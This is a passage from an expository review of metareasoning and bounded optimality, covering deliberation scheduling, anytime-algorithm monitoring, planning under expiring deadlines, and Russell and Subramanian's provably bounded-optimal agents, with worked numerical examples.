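| 3 | 1.15 | 1.85 | 2.369 | 0.316 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 2.35 | 2.617 | 0.191 |

If the robot had less than 0.69 seconds, it would spend all of it on the gear.

In this problem, the agent faces no penalty for delay itself, but when it spends a moment on the bolt, it gives up what that moment would have added to the gear.

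When the deadlines differ, the robot can use the last seconds only for objects still on the belt, so Dean and Boddy's algorithm works backwards from the latest deadline. Suppose the robot must react to the bolt after 1 second and to the gear after 3. The last two seconds can only go to the gear, and after two seconds of thought its value is rising at only 0.27 per second. The bolt's value rises faster than that throughout the first second, so the bolt gets that whole second, and the total value is 2.361. If the gear has the early deadline instead, the gear gets the first second and the bolt the other two, and the total falls to 2.129. The algorithm divides time into slices of a fixed length, and shortening the slices can bring its schedule as close to the best one as desired. The robot follows the schedule until it sees a new object, then calculates another.

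Dean and Boddy list the assumptions behind this result. They thought some were easy to relax, such as the assumption that switching between problems takes no time. They considered it much harder to drop the assumption that the total value is the sum of the separate values, because a robot that must coordinate its reactions cannot work on each problem independently.

They also assumed that the robot reacts instantly. If reactions take time, further thought may find a faster reaction. When only the total time matters, the robot should stop thinking once another second of thought saves less than a second of action. The robot must also choose when to take its sensor readings, because earlier readings leave more time to think but require it to predict further ahead.

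Dean and Boddy assume a single processor for deliberation and treat the time needed to compute the schedule as negligible. They write that, apart from its choice of what to think about and when, "the rest of the robot's intellectual capacities are fixed". A designer could use the rate of 0.316 in the example to work out what a slightly faster processor would be worth, but the robot has no option that uses that rate.

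### Checking progress while the program runs

A performance profile gives an average, and a particular run may go much better or worse. An agent that fixes its running time in advance cannot adjust for this. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) shows how to calculate the best stopping rule for an agent that checks its progress as it goes.

They replace the ordinary profile with a dynamic one, which gives the probability of reaching each quality level after another step, given the quality of the answer now. If U(q, t) is the utility of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, then the value of being in that situation is

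V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ P(q′ | q) · V(q′, t + 1) }.

The agent compares the value of stopping with the average value of the situations it might reach by continuing. It calculates these values by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end, as in the example with two checks on action B.

Suppose a program has an answer of quality 0.4. In each second it has an even chance of finding an answer of quality 1, and each second costs 0.1. It can run for at most 3 seconds. If the agent must fix the running time in advance, these are the expected results:

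| Running time | Expected quality | Time cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.400 | 0.0 | 0.400 |
| 1 second | 0.700 | 0.1 | 0.600 |
| 2 seconds | 0.850 | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| 3 seconds | 0.925 | 0.3 | 0.625 |

The best fixed time is 2 seconds, but in half of the runs the program finds the better answer in the first second and wastes the next one. An agent that checks after every second stops as soon as it has the better answer and otherwise continues until the limit. Its expected value is 0.75.

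Checking may itself take time. If each check lowers the agent's utility by less than 0.05, the agent here should check after every second. Between 0.05 and 0.075, it should check once, after the first second, and if the answer hasn't improved, let the program run to the limit without checking again. Above 0.075, it should run for 2 seconds without checking at all. Hansen and Zilberstein's framework determines how often to check as well as when to stop.

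Before the program runs, the method builds a table that shows whether the agent should stop at each combination of quality and time. The number of operations needed to build it grows in proportion to m²n, where m is the number of quality levels and n is the number of time steps, so ten levels and a hundred steps need around 10,000. During the run, the agent only looks up the relevant entry.

A simpler agent could look one step ahead at each check. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this is optimal if checking takes negligible time, the expected improvement does not grow as the answer gets better, and the harm from a further second of delay never falls. They think many applications meet these conditions. But they cite an inference method for belief networks, studied by Horvitz and John Breese, whose expected improvement is flat for several steps and then becomes substantial. A one-step agent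 may stop this method too early, as it did in the example with two checks.

All this requires the agent to know how good its current answer is, which can be difficult. In the travelling salesman problem, the shortest tour may have length 100 for one set of cities and 250 for another. A tour of length 260 is far from the best for the first set and close to it for the second, but there is no way to tell which case applies until the program has found the shortest tour. One solution is to measure quality by a limit on the possible error, as Horvitz did with the gap between the upper and lower limits on a probability. If no such limit is available, the agent must estimate the quality of its answer, and monitoring works only as well as that estimate.

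### Using idle time

A processor is often idle between tasks. In 2001 Horvitz described what he called continual computation, in which an agent uses this idle time to work on problems it may face later.

Suppose the conveyor-belt robot also has to grasp objects and can plan each grasp in advance. It is idle for 3 seconds, after which either a bolt or a gear will arrive and it must act at once. As before, the gear is worth twice as much as the bolt for any given amount of preparation. But if the bolt has a probability of 0.8 and the gear 0.2, the robot must weight the values by these probabilities. The expected value of preparing for t seconds is then 0.8(1 − e^(−t)) for the bolt and 0.4(1 − e^(−t)) for the gear. The best split is therefore the reverse of the earlier one, with 1.85 seconds for the bolt and 1.15 for the gear.

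Sometimes only a complete solution is useful, and the agent works during idle time to reduce how long someone will wait for it. If a problem has a 0.6 probability of coming up, each idle second spent on it reduces the expected wait by 0.6 seconds, however long the problem takes to solve. The agent should therefore solve the most probable problem first, then the next most probable.

By the same reasoning, an agent that already has a task should switch to preparing for the next one once the gain from further work falls below the expected gain from preparing. Continual computation therefore lengthens the agent's horizon, which is how much of the future its objective counts. Protos's objective ended with the treatment of one patient, whereas an agent that uses continual computation gains from having worked on a problem before anyone poses it. The agent still only decides how to use the processor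 time it has, and it needs probabilities for the problems that may come.

### Planning while options expire

On the conveyor belt, the deadlines are known and do not depend on what the robot decides. In planning, by contrast, each possible plan may have its own deadline. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, describe an agent that has to get to the airport by taxi or by bus. Working out the details of the bus journey is worthwhile only if the agent can finish before the bus leaves. In another of their examples, two partial plans each need about five more minutes of computation, and both expire in six. A planner that divides its time equally between them will finish neither, so it should work on only one.

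Choosing which partial plan to work on can be treated as a metareasoning problem. Several computational processes, each developing one partial plan, share a single processor. For each process, the scheduler has the probability that it will find a plan, and probability distributions for its computing time and its deadline. The scheduler learns the actual deadline only when the process finishes, because the agent may not discover until it has worked out the last step that, for example, the plan depends on catching a particular bus. The scheduler aims to maximise the probability that at least one process finishes with a plan that the agent can still use.

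One can write this scheduling problem as a Markov decision process in which each action gives the next unit of time to one process. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of processes, and Shperberg and colleagues proved that finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the deadlines are known. The proof translates the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to fit a weight limit, into a scheduling problem.

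When the deadlines are known, the best schedule is a list of processes in order of their deadlines, with a length of time for each. The scheduler can write this list in advance because it stops as soon as a process succeeds, and until then it learns only that no process has finished.

When deadlines are uncertain, it can be useful to revise the schedule partway through. In an example from the paper, plan 1 takes one unit of computing time with probability 0.1 and two units otherwise, and it has a 0.5 probability of being usable. Plan 2 takes two units and also has a 0.5 probability of being usable. Plan 3 takes three units and has a 0.6 probability. Plans 2 and 3 are of no use after four units. The best fixed schedule, plan 1 followed by plan 2, succeeds with probability 0.75. If plan 1 fails after one unit, there is just enough time left for plan 3, and a scheduler that switches to plan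 3 in that case succeeds with probability 0.755.

The problem also becomes easier if the processes have a suitable form of diminishing returns. The probability that all the processes fail is the product of their probabilities of failure, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The scheduler can then give each unit of time to the process whose log-probability of failure will fall the most, much as Dean and Boddy's robot did with values. Shperberg and colleagues proved that this case can be solved quickly when the deadlines are known. Their proof uses a result about factory jobs that run faster if the owner pays for extra resources, with the probability of failure in place of the payment.

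Real planning rarely has this form. A process usually has almost no chance of finishing until it has run for some time, and then the chance rises quickly. They therefore designed a greedy rule, which chooses only the next process to run. For each process, it finds the running time that gives the greatest reduction in the logarithm of the failure probability per unit of time. For example, a process with an even chance of success after 2 units scores −ln(0.5) / 2 = 0.35, while one with an 80 per cent chance after 5 units scores −ln(0.2) / 5 = 0.32, so the rule prefers the first. A further term, with an adjustable weight, favours processes with early deadlines.

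Shperberg and colleagues tested the rule on artificial problems and on data from OPTIC, an existing planner, working on a robot logistics competition. Each problem had between 2 and 100 processes, and they ran each method 500 times per setting. These are the average proportions of runs that produced a usable plan:

| Method | Deadlines known | Deadlines uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.82 | 0.73 |
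| Schedule that assumes diminishing returns | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Most promising plan first | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Equal turns | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Random choice | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The schedule that assumes diminishing returns did very well when the assumption was true and the deadlines were known. With 100 such processes, it succeeded in 99 per cent of runs, against 81 per cent for the greedy rule. When deadlines were uncertain, it had to treat an estimate as the real deadline, and it did no better than a random choice. The optimum could be calculated only for some of the problems with two processes, and on those the greedy rule fell short of it by 3 to 7 percentage points.

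The best setting gave the term for early deadlines a weight of zero, so an extra preference for urgent processes did not help. The rule still accounted for deadlines because it counted a process as successful only if it was likely to finish in time. The figures use each method's best setting, so they may be a little optimistic. The researchers also gave the scheduler its probability distributions in advance, whereas a real planner would have to estimate them while searching.

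The 2019 rule does not account for what a plan costs to carry out. If the taxi has no deadline, the rule always chooses it, even when the bus is far cheaper and the agent would almost certainly catch it. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning*, therefore gave each plan a cost and added a penalty for having no plan. Once the scheduler has found a usable plan, it must now decide whether to carry it out immediately or keep looking for a cheaper one, at the risk that the plan it has will expire.

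If the costs of different plans can depend on each other, even finding the scheduler's best first step is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete. A fixed order of processes may not be best even when all costs and deadlines are known. Suppose three processes could produce plans costing 0, 10 and 15, having no plan costs 100, and there is time for two units of computation. One unit spent on a process finds the free plan with probability 0.1, the plan costing 10 with probability 0.5, and the plan costing 15 with certainty. The scheduler should first try for the plan costing 10. If it succeeds, it should spend the other unit trying for the free plan, which brings the expected cost down to 9. If it fails, it should take the certain plan at 15. The expected cost of this strategy is 12, compared with 12.5 for the best fixed order.

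Deciding when to stop is much easier when only one process is still running. Finished plans keep their value until they expire, so the scheduler gains nothing by stopping between two expiry times. It only needs to calculate the expected cost of stopping at each expiry time and choose the time with the lowest. Shperberg and colleagues used this calculation in a new greedy rule for several processes. The rule estimates how quickly each process would reduce the expected cost if it ran now, and subtracts the rate it would achieve after a short delay, so a process that loses little by waiting can run later. This measures urgency more directly than an early deadline does. The urgency term was useful in this rule, and results were best when it had full weight.

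On the same kinds of problems as before, the new rule had an average cost of 66.7, compared with 94.8 for the 2019 rule and 144.6 for working on the most promising plan first. Where the researchers could calculate the optimum for two processes, the rule's cost was 3 to 29 per cent above it. They call this near-optimal, which seems generous for the upper end of the range. The rule took less than a second in every case, whereas solving one set of problems with only five processes exactly took about 36 hours.

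The scheduler in these tests decides when to start acting, but it must have a complete plan first and does no more planning once it starts. The agents that Lin and colleagues studied could return to planning after any step. A person going to the airport might well start walking towards the bus stop before deciding between the bus and a taxi.

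## What is a bounded-optimal agent, and who does the optimising?

Researchers chose the general form of each scheduler in advance. Dean and Boddy's robot, for example, always computes a schedule and follows it until a new object appears. A different program, perhaps one that does no scheduling, might sort the objects better on the same processor. Finding out requires comparing whole programs, and Russell and Subramanian worked out how to do this in 1995.

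Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, and in 1991 Russell and Wefald applied it to a program that solves the optimisation problem set by its architecture. Russell and Subramanian later added definitions exact enough to prove that a particular program is the best one.

### Agents, programs and machines

An agent receives percepts, such as the image of an envelope, and carries out actions, such as dropping the envelope into a bin. Its agent function, f, gives the action it takes after each possible history of percepts. The function describes what the agent does but not how it chooses its actions. Doing nothing counts as an action, so the function gives "no action" while the agent is still thinking.

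The agent's actions change the state of the environment, and the agent may see only part of that state. A utility function assigns a number to each complete history of states. V(f, E) is the utility of the history that results when an agent with function f acts in environment E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest V of any function, whether or not a machine could implement it.

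A physical agent consists of a program and an architecture. In this model, the architecture M is a fixed interpreter that the program cannot alter. At each time step, M takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action.

Running a program l on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M), which includes all of the program's delays. If a program needs ten steps to find a reply, the first nine entries are "no action", and by the tenth the reply may concern a percept that is out of date. A function is feasible for M if some program can produce it there:

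Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }.

Feasibility is much stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible only if some program gives it on time. The best move in chess is computable, for example, but no program on an ordinary computer could always find it within a tournament's time limit.

In this notation, the bounded-optimal program for M is

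l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run.

Here **E** is the set of environments with their probabilities, and "argmax" means the program with the highest value. Such a program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which has room for 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess. At least one has the best expected score under tournament rules, but nobody knows which.

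One attraction of bounded optimality was that a solution is guaranteed to exist. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recalls that he wanted a definition of intelligence that machines could satisfy, since no machine can maximise utility even in chess.

### Why they compare programs

Suppose a letter for bin 7 arrives at a sorting machine. The best way to handle that letter is to drop it into bin 7 without any computation, because computing only takes up time. A metalevel-rational agent that considered this letter alone would do so. But no program can do this for every letter, because it would need to know each address before reading it. Metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide only if the designer builds the machine for a single decision in a single situation. If the machine will only ever receive this one letter, the bounded-optimal program drops it into bin 7 without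 reading the address.

Russell and Subramanian conclude that a theory for designers should rank programs, because designers control the program, and the agent's actions and computations follow from it. Russell later argued more strongly that the idea of "the rational action" makes no sense for a bounded agent, because it requires the agent to do what it cannot work out. One can still ask which configuration of the agent would do best on average over the decisions it will face.

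The forum post *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* makes the same distinction between two definitions of a rational agent. One agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, and the other follows the policy of choosing the action with the highest expected utility. If computation used no resources, these would be the same policy. When the policy has to be an algorithm that uses resources, they can differ, because finding the best action in every state may use resources worth more than the resulting gain.

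Game theory has an example of how much this can matter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If players with unlimited reasoning play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to keep defecting. Abraham Neyman studied players who must each choose a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, to play for them. He proved that if the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the machines mostly cooperate. Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

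### Three kinds of time pressure

"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" simplifies the problem to make it possible to find provably best programs. It considers environments that divide the agent's work into separate episodes. Each episode ends with an action, after which the environment resets to a randomly chosen starting state. The total utility is the sum over episodes, so a program that does better on an average episode also does better overall.

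The programs are simple too. Each one is a fixed sequence of decision procedures, or rules. A rule is a black box with a running time t and a quality q, which is the expected reward from taking the action it recommends at the start of an episode. The machine runs the rules in order and keeps the recommendation of the best one it has completed. It acts on that recommendation when the deadline arrives or the sequence ends. Their example has three rules:

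- r₁ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- r₂ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- r₃ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

With a fixed deadline, the agent gains nothing by acting early, and an action after the deadline has no effect. By the first theorem, the best program is then a single rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If the deadline is at 6 seconds, this is r₂. If the agent ran r₁ first, r₂ would finish at 7 seconds and miss the deadline.

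With a fixed time cost of c per second, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest value of q − ct. The agent acts on only one recommendation, so time spent on any other rule is wasted. At a cost of 0.05 per second, r₁ is worth 0.1, r₂ 0.25 and r₃ 0.35. The ratio q/t is 0.1 for all three rules, so r₃ is the best at any cost below 0.1 per second, and all three have negative value at any higher cost. Russell and Subramanian note that a fixed cost can only be an approximation for short periods, since utility cannot fall forever.

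The third case is a stochastic deadline, in which the agent knows only the probability that the deadline will fall at each moment. A signal announces the deadline when it comes, and the agent immediately gives its best recommendation so far. The paper does not cover the case without a signal, which it compares to deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk being "scooped".

Here a sequence of rules can be better than any single one, because a quick rule provides some answer if the deadline comes early. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the agent runs r₁, r₂ and r₃ in order. With probability 0.2 the deadline comes before r₁ finishes, and the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.5 it comes while r₂ is running, and the agent gets 0.2 from r₁. With probability 0.3 it comes after r₂ finishes at 7 seconds, and the agent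 gets 0.5. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rule r₃ would finish at 14 seconds, so it never contributes.

These are the values of all the sequences that run the rules in order of quality:

| Program | Rules finish after (seconds) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 | 0.21 |
| r₁, r₂ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r₁, r₃ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| r₂, r₃ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
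| r₁, r₂, r₃ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four programs tie for the best value, so the machine can do as well with r₂ alone as with any sequence. Running r₁ first adds 0.06 by giving the agent an answer between 2 and 5 seconds, but it also subtracts 0.06 by delaying r₂ by 2 seconds. The tie depends on these particular numbers. If r₁ had a quality of 0.25, running it before r₂ would be worth 0.275, while r₂ alone would still be worth 0.25.

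With only three rules, the designer can check every sequence, but the number of sequences grows quickly as rules are added. Russell and Subramanian first prove that some optimal sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality, since a worse rule that runs after a better one cannot change what the agent does. For 40 rules, that still leaves 2^40 sequences, or about a trillion.

Their third theorem gives a quicker method, based on dynamic programming. A rule that finishes at time t improves the agent's answer only if the deadline comes after t, so its gain is the improvement in quality times the probability that it does. In the example, r₁ adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 when it finishes after 2 seconds, and r₂ adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it finishes after 7. A rule's gain depends only on the previous rule and the finishing time, so the method can build a table of the best sequence that ends with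 each rule at each time. The number of steps is proportional to n²L, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. For 40 rules that take between 1 and 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million steps.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine to see how much the best sequence gains in practice. The machine scans the postcode on each envelope, and a neural network reads it and recommends a bin. The deadline for each letter is the arrival of the next one. A letter scores 1 in the right bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time, so every program starts with rejection as its default answer.

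An existing sorter used a single neural network on a chip. The simulation made 40 networks available, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network with running time t was assumed to read the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59 per cent after 1 second, 83 per cent after 2 and 99 per cent after 5. The simulation compared four kinds of program by their utility per second, which took into account accuracy, rejection rate and sorting speed.

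| Program | How the designer chooses it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-optimal sequence | Best sequence drawn from all 40 networks | About 7 per cent better than the best single network at 6 letters a minute |
| Best single network | Highest expected value of any one network | Best overall at around 6 letters a minute, like the sequence |
| 50 per cent network | Running time equal to the average gap between letters | As good as the best single network at average gaps of up to 2 seconds, far worse above 5 seconds |
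| 90 per cent network | Finishes before the next letter nine times out of ten | Poor at average gaps of up to 3 seconds, about equal to the best single network above 4 seconds |

When letters arrive quickly, the sequence benefits from having a few short networks instead of one longer one. When they arrive slowly, it benefits from rejecting fewer letters, because a short network provides an answer if the next letter arrives unusually early. A further test kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds but varied how much the gaps differed from one another. The sequence's advantage grew as arrivals became less predictable, while its own performance hardly changed.

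The 7 per cent gain required no extra hardware, but it depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured on real networks. Networks that run for more than 6 seconds hardly differ in quality on this curve, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that this is why the 90 per cent network catches up.

### Programs that need only a faster machine

A program is not strictly bounded-optimal if another program on the same machine does even slightly better, and a small change in the machine may change which program is best. Complexity theorists solve a similar problem by calling an algorithm optimal if no other algorithm is faster by more than some constant factor on large problems.

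Russell and Subramanian apply the same idea to agents. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal on a machine M if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

Here n is the complexity of the environment, and V* is the lowest value the program achieves in any environment of that complexity. kM is a version of M that is k times faster or has k times as much memory. So if the program falls short of the best one, running it on a faster or larger machine is enough to close the gap. The definition is useful in practice only if k is not enormous.

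In ordinary complexity theory, running a program on a faster machine is equivalent to running it for longer. That isn't true for an agent under time pressure, because the letters keep arriving while it computes. The definition therefore assumes a faster machine in an unchanged environment.

Under this looser standard, a designer can build a single program without knowing what kind of time pressure it will face. Russell and Subramanian call a program universal if it is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every kind of time pressure in a family, provided that time pressure does not affect which actions are better than others. To construct one, the designer finds the best program for a fixed deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs these programs in sequence. With the three rules from the example, nothing finishes within 1 second, r₁ is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and r₃ is best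 for 8, so the universal program runs r₁ twice and then r₃.

On a machine four times faster than the original, the universal program finishes r₁ after 0.5 seconds and r₃ after 2.75 seconds. The specialist program for the uniform deadline runs r₁ and then r₂ at the original speed, finishing them after 2 and 7 seconds. At every moment, the universal program has an answer at least as good as the specialist's.

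The factor of four comes from the doubling. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) explains it using contract algorithms, which must be given a time limit in advance. To have an answer ready at an unpredictable moment, one can run such an algorithm repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keep the latest result. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. Just before the 15th second, for example, the 8-second run is almost complete, but the longest finished run took only 4 seconds. The elapsed time is then almost 3.75 times the length of that run, and this ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer. On a machine four times faster, the longest finished run will therefore always include at least as much computation as an ordinary machine could have done in the elapsed time.

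No other series of time limits on a single processor has a lower ratio. If each limit is three times the previous one, or one and a half times, the ratio rises to 4.5. With several processors, the runs can overlap and the ratio falls. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio for m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and approaches one as m grows.

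The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, it stops at the signal. With a fixed time cost, the program cannot determine when to stop, because the right moment depends on the cost. The designer then has to supply an aspiration level, which is the quality the specialist program would have achieved when it acted, and the universal program stops as soon as it reaches that level. This resembles the aspiration level in Simon's satisficing, except that the designer derives it from the optimal program.

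Russell and Subramanian also built universal programs for the mail sorter. On a machine four times faster, these had higher throughput and accuracy than the specialist programs on the ordinary machine, whatever the average gap between letters. The faster machine favours the universal programs, so the comparison measures how much extra hardware can make up for not knowing the deadline.

### What the designer does

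In the mail sorter, the designer does nearly all of the optimising. The designer specifies the environment and the utility function, chooses the class of machines, finds a method for constructing the best program, and proves that the method works. To apply the method to a particular sorter, the designer also needs the running time and quality of each network and the probability distribution of the gaps between letters. The dynamic programming runs before the first letter arrives.

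The finished program is much simpler than the process that produced it. It runs a list of networks in order, stores the latest recommendation, and acts on it when the next letter arrives. The networks run in order of increasing quality, so the latest recommendation is always the best so far and the program does not need to store the qualities. Nor does it contain the penalty for delay or the deadline probabilities that determined which networks are on the list.

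This fits the formal theory, in which the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem. Russell and Subramanian say that some agents may represent it explicitly, but that this is "by no means required". *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* goes further, proposing in its abstract that rationality is a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer.

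A bounded-optimal program may make errors that its designer can foresee. The best mail-sorting program will send some letters to the wrong bin because reading them more reliably would take too long. Russell notes that many researchers now interpret evidence of human irrationality similarly, as mistakes expected from a program well suited to the limits of human hardware.

The theory allows agents that optimise while they run. Protos and MGSS* are programs too, and on a suitable machine the best program may well be one that estimates the value of its own computations. Russell and Subramanian suggested studying search programs of this kind as a next step. But in their theory, such estimates are worthwhile only if they improve the program's actions enough to make up for the time they take.

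The designer's own computing, by contrast, does not count, because V measures only how well the program performs once it is running. This is reasonable for a mail sorter, since one calculation serves millions of letters, but less so for a program used only once. For richer classes of programs, finding the best one may also be far too difficult. Russell and Subramanian admit that they presented only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is likely to be hard to achieve for more complex ones.

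A learning algorithm can do part of the designer's work. In their proposal, the algorithm uses practice episodes to learn one rule for each possible running time and to estimate each rule's quality. The method described above then arranges the rules in a sequence. Suppose each learned rule is at most 0.02 worse than the best rule with the same running time, and each quality estimate is off by at most 0.01. The resulting program is then at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 worse than the bounded-optimal one. The estimation error counts twice because the estimates may be too high for the chosen sequence and too low for a better one.

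Even here, the learning algorithm is outside the agent, and the designer still has to supply the running times and the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian left learning the times and the distribution for future work. They also thought an agent that did its own learning would be harder to analyse. If its program were too small to hold everything useful, the best configuration might keep changing, and the agent would have to plan over a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

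## What did these agents know about themselves, and why so little?

The finished mail-sorting program holds a list of networks and almost nothing else about its own computing. Horvitz proposed a fuller self-description in 1987, writing, "We wish to include knowledge about the reasoner in the reasoning problem." His control program would separately store how each inference method performs as it runs, the rules for combining speed, precision and clarity into a single utility, and the losses caused by delay in typical situations.

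All three concern a computation or the value of its result. His formula for the time a problem needs also has a term for the agent's background, which includes its hardware, problem-solving architecture and knowledge about problem solving. But the intensive-care example in the same paper leaves out the hardware and uses only precision curves, a stored default rule and a discount for delay.

A curve measured in seconds on a particular processor already contains everything about that processor that a program needs to decide when to stop. On a machine twice as fast, the curves would be half as long along the time axis. A designer would have to measure them again, and the program would then stop at different times without any information about why.

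### An inventory

Later agents had much the same kind of information about themselves.

| Agent | Information about its own computing | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Protos | Current limits on the probability, how quickly they converge, the cost of delay | Its own inference, the researchers' measurements, a physician's judgements |
| Dean and Boddy's conveyor-belt robot | A performance profile for each procedure, the deadline for each object in view | Its designers and its sensors |
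| Hansen and Zilberstein's monitored algorithm | Quality of the current answer, time elapsed, chance of improvement | Checks during the run, a profile prepared in advance |
| Mail sorter | The order in which to run its networks | Its designer, who also used running times, accuracies and the deadline distribution |
| Grid-world agent of Lin and colleagues | Upper and lower bounds on the cost of each move, the latest change in the upper bounds, the cost of thinking | Its own planner and the given model of the world |
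| Callaway and colleagues' learned policy | The cost and likely results of each computation, four weights | The researchers and practice problems |

Russell and Subramanian described each rule in the least detail, giving only its running time and quality. Their method would treat a neural network and a table of rules identically if they had the same running time and quality. It accounts for the machine's memory only through the running time of the largest procedure that fits in it.

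None of these agents had information about where its machine was, who paid for it, what else ran on it, or whether it would still be running the next day. Dean and Boddy gave their robot a processor to itself, and Russell and Subramanian's architecture runs a single program, so neither model includes anything that could compete for the machine.

Some of the papers mention a system's price and lifetime, but as matters for whoever is choosing between systems. Horvitz wrote that a full account of an agent's net value should include the expense of setting up and maintaining its hardware. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) calculate the value of a new ability by multiplying the average gain per problem by the number of problems the agent meets per day and by its expected lifetime in days. An ability that adds 0.08 to the average problem is worth 240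 to an agent that meets ten problems a day for 300 days. The lifetime helps the designer decide whether to build the ability in, but the agent doesn't need it to solve any of the 3,000 problems.

One example in Horvitz's 1987 paper goes further. To illustrate an objective with several parts, he imagines a crate-stacking robot that must weigh, among other things, how far it is from supplies of electrical power and oil, how quickly it can make a new plan, and how close it is to other robots that might help it. This robot would have information about what keeps it running, but Horvitz mentions it only in passing and goes on to work out the case of the patient.

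### Where the information came from

People usually measured the agent from outside, by running its procedures on sample problems and asking an expert about the cost of delay. Horvitz thought there was much opportunity for programs to learn about their own performance automatically. His dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes using Protos to study how to construct time-dependent utility models from observations.

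Researchers added learning piecemeal. Russell and Subramanian's proposed method learns only the rules and their quality, and Callaway and colleagues' method learns only the four weights.

Lin and colleagues avoided both measurement and training by having the agent watch its own planner. They considered having it learn more detailed patterns in how the planner improved, but a planner's progress depends heavily on the environment and the rough policy it starts from, so what an agent learned about itself in one setting might mislead it in another.

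Horvitz also suggested that a program may be unable to examine its own beliefs without changing them, much as a physical measurement can disturb the thing measured. He credits the idea to discussions with David Heckerman.

### Reasoning about reasoning

Metareasoning uses up the time it is meant to save. If Protos had spent ten seconds working out whether ten more seconds of inference were worthwhile, the patient would have had to wait for both. An agent could work out how much metareasoning to do, but that calculation also takes time, and the agent could then ask how long to spend on it.

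When a theory of rational choice allows for the chooser's limits, each decision seems to need a higher-order decision about how to make it. Thorstad calls this the regress problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* and reviews two responses to it. One weakens the standards a rational agent must meet, and the other judges behaviour by the rationality of the deliberation that produced it. Bounded optimality resembles the second, since it assesses the whole program and leaves open how much time the program spends on metareasoning.

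Designers of working systems had to limit how much an agent reasoned about its own reasoning, because otherwise it might analyse its own analysis forever. Horvitz wanted a principled way to decide how many levels of reasoning to use, but he expected that designers would often have to set a limit on this metalevel effort by experiment or by assumption.

Horvitz and Breese looked for the ideal division of time between the levels. They split the total time t into three parts:

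t = t_e + t_m + t_mm.

t_e is the time spent solving the problem, t_m is the time spent on metareasoning, and t_mm is the time spent deciding how to divide time between the two. The equations were solved in advance for several families of problem, so the agent only has to put a few numbers into a finished formula. This makes t_mm a small constant, which ends the regress.

The first agent only decides when to stop. If its profile is 1 − e^(−kt_e), where t_e is the time spent computing, and each second of delay costs c, it should compute for ln(k/c)/k seconds. In one example, k is 0.1, the formula takes 0.01 seconds to evaluate, and delay costs 0.04 per second, so the agent should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the cost of delay doubles, it should compute for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02.

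In a second model, the agent can also spend time planning its solution, which makes the solving faster. With a belief network, for instance, it might first rearrange the network into a form that is easier to calculate. Suppose the quality after t_m seconds of planning and t_e seconds of solving is 1 − 1/((1 + t_m) · t_e), so each second of planning adds as much to the solving speed as the agent had to begin with. Leaving out the tiny constant t_mm, Horvitz and Breese's equations give these results:

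| Cost of delay per second | Best planning time | Best solving time | Net value | Best net value without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.971 | 0.937 |
| 0.008 | 4 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.888 | 0.821 |
| 0.125 | 1 second | 2 seconds | 0.375 | 0.293 |

Planning takes almost half of the time when delay does little harm and a third when it does a lot. Horvitz similarly reports in his dissertation that it can be valuable to spend some of a scarce supply of computing on deliberating about how to solve a problem.

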